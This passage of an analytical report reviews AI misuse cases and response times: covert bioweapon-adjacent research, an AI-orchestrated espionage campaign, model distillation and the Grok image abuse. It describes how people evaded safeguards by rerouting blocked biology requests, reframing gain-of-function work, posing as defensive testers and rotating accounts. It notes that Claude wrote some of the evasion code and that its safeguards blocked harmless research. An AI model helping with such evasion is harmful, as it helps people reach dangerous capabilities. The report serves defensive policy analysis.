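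Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days. The developers then added a test to confirm that sensitive prompts went to a more permissive model and never to Claude. They had Claude write much of the code, describing the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued after the classifier blocked the grant application. Claude edited material from the project, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

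In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu viruses. The viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread easily between humans. The researcher did all of this work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this was because its classifiers block such work on stronger models.

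Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. This may understate Claude's role, since the tasks included designing studies and prioritizing experiments. Still, neither model can do expert-level biology, so the case supports the practice of keeping dangerous requests away from stronger models.

The third case shows how much help a user can still get from Claude Opus 5, the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifier blocks a biology request. A reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger.

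In the last two cases, the classifier let most of the work through by design. One researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and build software to turn them into painkillers and other medicines. The catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. That instruction is suspicious, but scientists have ordinary reasons to hide unpublished results.

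Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These two researchers were experts working on new molecules. A classifier that blocked them would also block many people developing medicines.

### What the cases are evidence of

Some descriptions of the cases went further than Anthropic's evidence. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz called them "potential plots". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, told the newspaper they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

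Anthropic says the cases show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls for significant dual-use work, often knowing that the work is dual use. It says the cases don't show that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

The difference matters when reviewers label the cases. The evidence would support a label such as "concealed dual-use research", but not "weapons development". Recording the second label would train the next detector on a guess about intent.

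### From messages to accounts and institutions

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work. It now argues that a company also needs to know about the account and institution behind a request, and to retain enough data to notice misuse. Investigators would then ask not only whether a message is dangerous, but also who is doing the research, who is paying for it and whether anyone has tried to hide it.

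The company used this approach to review 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

A few specialists could review 35 projects individually, but not a month's worth of biology questions. A project also gives them more to judge, because a grant application or progress report may reveal its purpose, funder and laboratory, while a single question about a protein usually reveals none of these.

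The sweep also shows that an institution's name is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts it considered concerning. If five were, banning all 35 would stop six ordinary projects for every concerning one. Anthropic can ban these users anyway because they are in regions it doesn't serve. It can't use location to justify banning a dangerous project in the United States or another supported country, and the sweep didn't cover those countries.

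A sweep also can't count research that the company has no record of. After the May bans, for example, users of the chikungunya platform still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

Even so, checks on accounts can add a second layer of protection where a classifier is missing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of exchanges between its models and contractors. A company can identify its contractors more easily than a reseller's customers, so the risk was probably lower than with public users. But Anthropic would have needed other safeguards to notice a contractor misusing the models.

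### Trusted access programs

If a company can't tell from a request what the sender intends, it can check who the sender is before giving them a more capable model. Anthropic argues that trusted access programs of this kind are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. Filters would still block the most dangerous content, but vetted researchers could do work that the public version doesn't allow.

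Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The company says participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, even if they qualified for the company's academic lab discounts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in this class is also available only to vetted organizations.

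OpenAI similarly offers a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

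Both programs vet organizations instead of trying to infer a scientist's intent from each question. OpenAI also requires a service agreement, which gives it a known customer to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Trusted access can make strict public safeguards easier to justify. As with other interim measures, a company needs less evidence to block a request when a mistaken block does the user less harm, and a virologist who can get trusted access loses less when the public model refuses. This works only if approval is fairly quick.

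### Objections from researchers and unequal access

Fable 5's launch showed how strict safeguards can disrupt legitimate work. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned that the model would send some biology and chemistry questions to an older one. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that harmless requests kept triggering the safeguards while Anthropic was adjusting them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

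Cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that such restrictions could slow the search for new treatments and lead to harsh rules for existing biotechnology. If every new model had Fable 5's original safeguards, people could not get answers about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's August update fixed much of this for everyday questions but not for drug developers, whose work overlaps most with dangerous research.

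Trusted access also favors established institutions. A small laboratory may have a useful project but no staff to complete a security review, and a student may have no institution willing to apply for them. Access to Mythos 5.1 began with a set of US organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. Most of the research in Anthropic's sweep was ordinary science, but the people doing that research would probably not qualify for trusted access.

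Weber defends this kind of exclusion. He argues that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, so AI companies should deny researchers from those countries access to the most capable models. The strength of his argument depends on how much those models add to what is available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. If a less restricted model caught up, the exclusion would still burden ordinary scientists but prevent much less harm. The chikungunya platform was already sending refused requests to another company's model.

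A respected institution can also host dangerous work. The bird flu researcher appeared to work at a credible institution, and scientists in a program like Biopreparat could honestly describe their work as defensive. A company should vet the project and the laboratory's controls as well as the employer, and keep monitoring accounts after approving them.

Gounder (2026), a physician, raises a different objection in *Anthropic report*, arguing that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails would have stopped this use of AI. Her summary that the company "blocked five concerning chats" gives it too much credit, because Claude provided at least some help in all five cases. But her main point also applies to trusted access, because if the program is voluntary, a company can relax its criteria when a competitor offers easier access.

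### A similar weakness in DNA screening

An AI model can help design a protein toxin, but someone still has to make it, which often involves ordering DNA that encodes the protein. DNA synthesis companies use software to screen these orders for known dangers. According to Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, this software was not necessarily designed to detect engineered sequences. It could therefore miss unfamiliar threats, much like a classifier trained only on familiar harms.

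In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI design software to produce variants of dangerous proteins and found that thousands of them passed biosecurity screening.

The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, traces the discovery to preparations for a workshop in October 2023. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker to generate alternative sequences for the toxin ricin. They sent these to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed screening.

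At the workshop, the researchers met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, who warned them against distributing their paper. They worked with DNA synthesis companies and the suppliers of the companies' screening tools to develop patches that updated the threat databases and adjusted the software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes this as a cross-sector effort. The patches were in use by the time the main paper appeared in *Science*.

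The Tech places the ricin test before the October 2023 workshop, but *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from *Science*, dates Wittmann's exercise to 2024. The later date may refer to a larger round of tests. The paper came out on October 2, 2025, so if the earlier date is right, a working fix took at most about two years from discovery. It may have taken much less time, since that period also includes writing and publishing the paper.

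In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. These sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would produce a working toxin. The researchers therefore had plenty of examples but uncertain labels. Wittmann and colleagues partly addressed this by focusing on the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

The researchers also started from a list of known toxins and could generate variants of each, an advantage that AI companies often lack. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting new synthetic proteins that could be dangerous will be a significant challenge. A database of known threats may be little help with a protein that resembles none of them.

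Screening orders also misses people who have their own equipment for turning a design into a protein. James Diggans, who co-wrote the paper, discusses this gap in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) and points to a 2023 US executive order that encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers. That check would happen before the sale, when the maker knows who the buyer is but not what they will design.

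## How long recognition and response have taken

The patches for DNA screening took up to two years from discovery, while Sangfor can usually update its guardrail in less than a day. Few published cases give enough dates to show where most AI misuse falls between those figures. In the table of ten incidents below, an empty cell means the sources give no date, and "by" means they give only the latest possible date.

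| Incident | Earliest dated misuse | Detection | Disruption | New rule or safeguard | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of OpenAI's models | Fall 2024 | Fall 2024 | Fall 2024 | | January 29, 2025 |
| Data extortion with Claude | June 2025 | June 2025 | By August 27, 2025 | Classifier begun by August 27, 2025 | August 27, 2025 |
| Telegram dating bot | | | | | August 27, 2025 |
| AI-run espionage campaign | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Late September 2025 | By November 13, 2025 | November 13, 2025 |
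| Sexualized images made with Grok | December 25, 2025 | By early January 2026 | By January 15, 2026 | December 2026 (EU ban) | By January 5, 2026 |
| Copying of Claude by three Chinese companies | | | | By February 23, 2026 | February 23, 2026 |
| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | April 22, 2026 | By June 10, 2026 | | June 9, 2026 | By June 28, 2026 |
| Dating-app network | April 2026 | | By August 2026 | | September 2026 |
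| Russian drone-swarm software | Mid-May 2026 | | By August 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Covert biology platform | May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | | September 2026 |

Anthropic is the original source for the dates in eight of the ten rows. For the copying of OpenAI's models, the dates come from journalists citing unnamed sources. For the Grok case, a regulator and outside researchers supplied most of the dates.

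In four rows, the earliest dated misuse and the detection fall in the same period. The companies published no earlier date, so the misuse may have gone on for months before they detected it.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

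In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, then investigated and learned what it was. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Recognition and interim action together therefore took about ten days, but Anthropic doesn't give separate dates for them.

Ten days is quick for an investigation, but the attack was much faster. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to enter a database with stolen credentials, download its contents and sort them by intelligence value. If an account stayed active for one more day, Claude could have done this at least four more times. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the intrusions succeeded after it first noticed the campaign.

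Anthropic's account also gives no start date for the campaign. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were running defensive tests, which kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK also dates the campaign to September 2025, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm the date.

Anthropic published the case on November 13, about seven weeks after the ten days ended. By then it had improved its cyber classifiers and was building prototypes of an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. On November 14 it corrected the announcement, in which it had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

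An earlier case had given Anthropic some warning. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The company's November report dates this finding to June, so the public learned of it two to three months later.

Anthropic began developing a classifier for this kind of attack but doesn't say when it was ready. The espionage campaign was discovered only weeks after the August report, and nobody outside the company knows whether the new classifier helped detect it.

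The only dated rule change for cyber misuse is Anthropic's August 2025 revision of its usage policy. The company cited a report published in March, about five months earlier.

### Covert copying of models

The copying in the table is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers noticed suspected copying of OpenAI's models in the fall of 2024 and told OpenAI. They believed the people involved might be linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts.

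The public learned of this on January 29, 2025, one to four months after Microsoft noticed it. DeepSeek had just released a model that rivaled leading American ones, and OpenAI said it was reviewing signs of copying. Seetharaman and Arámburo report that on February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that the memo described copying throughout the previous year, so blocking the first accounts had not ended it.

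Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single request could look like ordinary data analysis, but the copying became visible when tens of thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By the time Anthropic announced this and two other campaigns, it had built several classifiers to detect copying, but it doesn't say when any of the three campaigns began or when it noticed them.

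The counts in its September report were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

Part of the increase may reflect better detection or a change in method. By the summer, DeepSeek and Moonshot were also secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers.

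The figures for Alibaba are the best evidence that copying grew after Anthropic had recognized it. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic told two senators in a letter dated June 10 that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges took place in May and early June, at least 122 million of the 151 million must have come between June 6 and July 31, or about 2.2 million a day.

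This comparison assumes that Anthropic counted the same way both times. It may have later traced some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, which would make the growth smaller. But Alibaba was still collecting answers in July, after Anthropic had strengthened its classifiers for copying when it released Fable 5 on June 9 and had identified the campaign by June 10.

Attackers can also search for gaps faster than an AI developer can close them. Anthropic describes a company that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defenses stopped the vast majority, but even a 0.1% success rate would have given the company at least 12 working techniques. The company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

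Anthropic's terms already prohibited this copying, but in June, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote that US export controls did not cover unauthorized copying at this scale.

### Dating scams and weapons software

Anthropic's August 2025 report included the Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for scammers. The earliest dated activity of the much larger dating-app network came about eight months later. Publishing the first case evidently didn't prevent the second, though the operators may have been unconnected.

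Anthropic says it "discovered" more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks in April 2026. Investigators may have found them in April, or found them later by examining traffic from April. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted by August, so the bans could have come within days of that activity or four months later. At the studio's rate of about 170,000 messages a day, each extra month would have added about 5 million messages.

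The Russian drone project is the only weapons software case with a published start date. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May. Anthropic banned the accounts by the end of August, so detection and disruption together took at most three and a half months. The accounts were months old when the weapons work began, so comparing new accounts with old ones could have put this team in the wrong group.

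Anthropic recognized weapons software as a new category sometime after its November 2025 report and had launched the new classifiers by September 2026. Getting from recognition to a detector therefore took at most about ten months. It may have taken much less, but Anthropic doesn't say when it identified the first case.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and have it remove the person's clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that people used it to make at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

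The case is unusual because outsiders recorded most of the steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 – January 1, 2026 | Researchers at AI Forensics collect 50,000 posts that mention Grok |
| Start of January | X warns users about making illegal content |
| January 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| January 9 | X and xAI reply |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
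| By January 15 | X says it has stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people |
| October 14 | Ofcom publishes another update on the investigation |
| Early December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect |

The earliest dated evidence comes from AI Forensics. More than half of the images it studied showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) quotes a warning X issued at the start of January. The warning suggests that the company knew of the problem by then. X announced restrictions on the feature up to two weeks later, or three weeks after the AI Forensics sample began.

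Ofcom (2026) welcomed the restrictions but continued its investigation. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people only where this was illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform.

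Ofcom opened a formal investigation one week after first contact, but was still publishing updates nine months later. The process is slow by design because the law requires Ofcom to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and let the company respond before the final decision. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December.

Regulators took a long time to act even though they had recognized the harm. Sharing these images was already illegal in the UK, and Ofcom had fined a nudification site over its age checks. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of existing rules.

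EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service before they cause harm. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company that leaves a feature out of its risk assessment is less likely to test it or watch for misuse.

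### Which step was slowest

The next table works out the lags for cases with enough dates. Recognition has no column because none of the sources dates it separately.

| Incident | First misuse to detection | Detection to disruption | Disruption to disclosure | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of OpenAI's models | | Under 3 months | 1–4 months | Ending the copying, which continued into 2026 |
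| Espionage campaign | | About 10 days | About 7 weeks | Disclosure |
| Grok images | Up to 2 weeks | Up to 2 weeks | Public before disruption | Regulators' decisions |
| Copying by Alibaba | Up to 7 weeks | Over 7 weeks | Public before it stopped | Ending the copying |
| Dating-app network | | Up to 4 months | Up to 5 months | Unclear |
| Drone-swarm software | Up to 3.5 months, including disruption | | Up to 4 months | Unclear |
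| Biology platform | | Under a month | About 4 months | Disclosure, or keeping the operator out |

"Slowest" here means the slowest measurable step. In the espionage case, disclosure took about five times as long as the ten-day response, but the attackers might have used Claude for even longer before anyone noticed.

Companies could usually ban known accounts within days or weeks, but they had much more trouble ending the activity, especially when the operator had money and a steady supply of new accounts.

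### How quickly banned operators return

The operator of the covert biology platform regained access to Claude within days of the May 2026 bans. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. The resellers behind such campaigns plan for bans, and one managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 accounts in ten days.

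If a company takes *D* days to find and ban an operator, and the operator needs *R* days to return, the share of time the operator has access is:

*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If an operator is banned after 30 days and takes 3 days to return, it has access 91% of the time. Cutting the investigation to 10 days lowers this to 77%. Keeping the 30-day investigation but delaying the operator's return to 30 days lowers it to 50%. In this example, stronger checks on new accounts would help more than a much faster investigation.

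Safeguards can protect a model even when the operator still has an account. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards made its attacks less effective. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

### Legal reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

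Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. When the 72 hours begin depends on what the developer knows. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, they began once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

California's law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
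- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A new kind of misuse by users would usually have to qualify as a catastrophic risk. The law sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have played one of a few roles, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

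On the published facts, none of the ten incidents would clearly have triggered California's deadline. The espionage campaign comes closest, but Anthropic reported no damage large enough to count, and people approved the main steps of the attack. Alibaba copied Claude's answers, not its weights. The dating apps, the drone software and the biology platform had no known link to harm on that scale.

If the espionage campaign had qualified, Anthropic could probably have met the 15-day deadline, since it was working with authorities within ten days. It might have missed a 72-hour deadline that started with the first suspicious activity. But the company didn't yet know what it had found, so the 72 hours might have started later.

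These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to tell the government about a known disaster, but not how long it can take to notice misuse. A company that stops a new kind of misuse before it causes catastrophic harm may not have to report it. The EU deadlines described earlier also apply only to serious incidents.

A regulator can also set a deadline in response to public reports, as Ofcom did with Grok. It gave X four days to explain itself, without waiting for X to decide that an incident had occurred. This works well when the harm is visible on a social network, but a regulator would have had no public reports of the drone software to act on.

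### Biases in the published dates

Published detection lags probably make detection look faster than it is, because a case has a detection date only if someone detected it. Suppose 100 new scams begin on the same day, and a company finds half after one month and the other half after a year. A report written after six months would include only the first 50 and give an average lag of one month, while the true average is six and a half months.

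Evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own detection suggests that some misuse lasts much longer than these cases. One jailbreak prompt mentioned earlier had been online for over 240 days and still worked.

A company may also be unable to determine when an operation began. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers a scam on the scam's 60th day, the conversations from the first month are already gone. The detection lag measured from the earliest surviving conversation would be 30 days, half the true figure.

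Companies also choose which cases to publish and when. According to Mahmood's testimony to Congress, OpenAI and Google published disclosures about model copying on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic published one on February 23. The three companies are unlikely to have independently finished their investigations within 11 days of each other. Anthropic sent the senators its letter about Alibaba before a hearing on AI, when it wanted the government's help against copying. The political calendar may explain these dates better than the length of the investigations.

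There are good reasons to wait before publishing. A report can show an operator which mistake exposed it, and victims may need time to secure their systems. After the biology platform came back, Anthropic learned that the platform's developers were testing whether sensitive questions went to other companies' models. Anthropic might have learned less if it had published the case in May.

Other companies can learn of a case before the public does, even when the disclosure lag is long. Microsoft told OpenAI about the suspected copying months before it became public, and Anthropic shared its findings on the biology platform in May. The date of the first private warning would better show how quickly other companies could protect themselves, but companies rarely publish it.

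Companies could make future cases much easier to compare by publishing four dates for each one: the earliest linked activity in their records, the first alert, the first ban and the first warning to others. Dates rounded to the nearest week would reveal little to an operator, but would have filled many of the empty cells in these tables.
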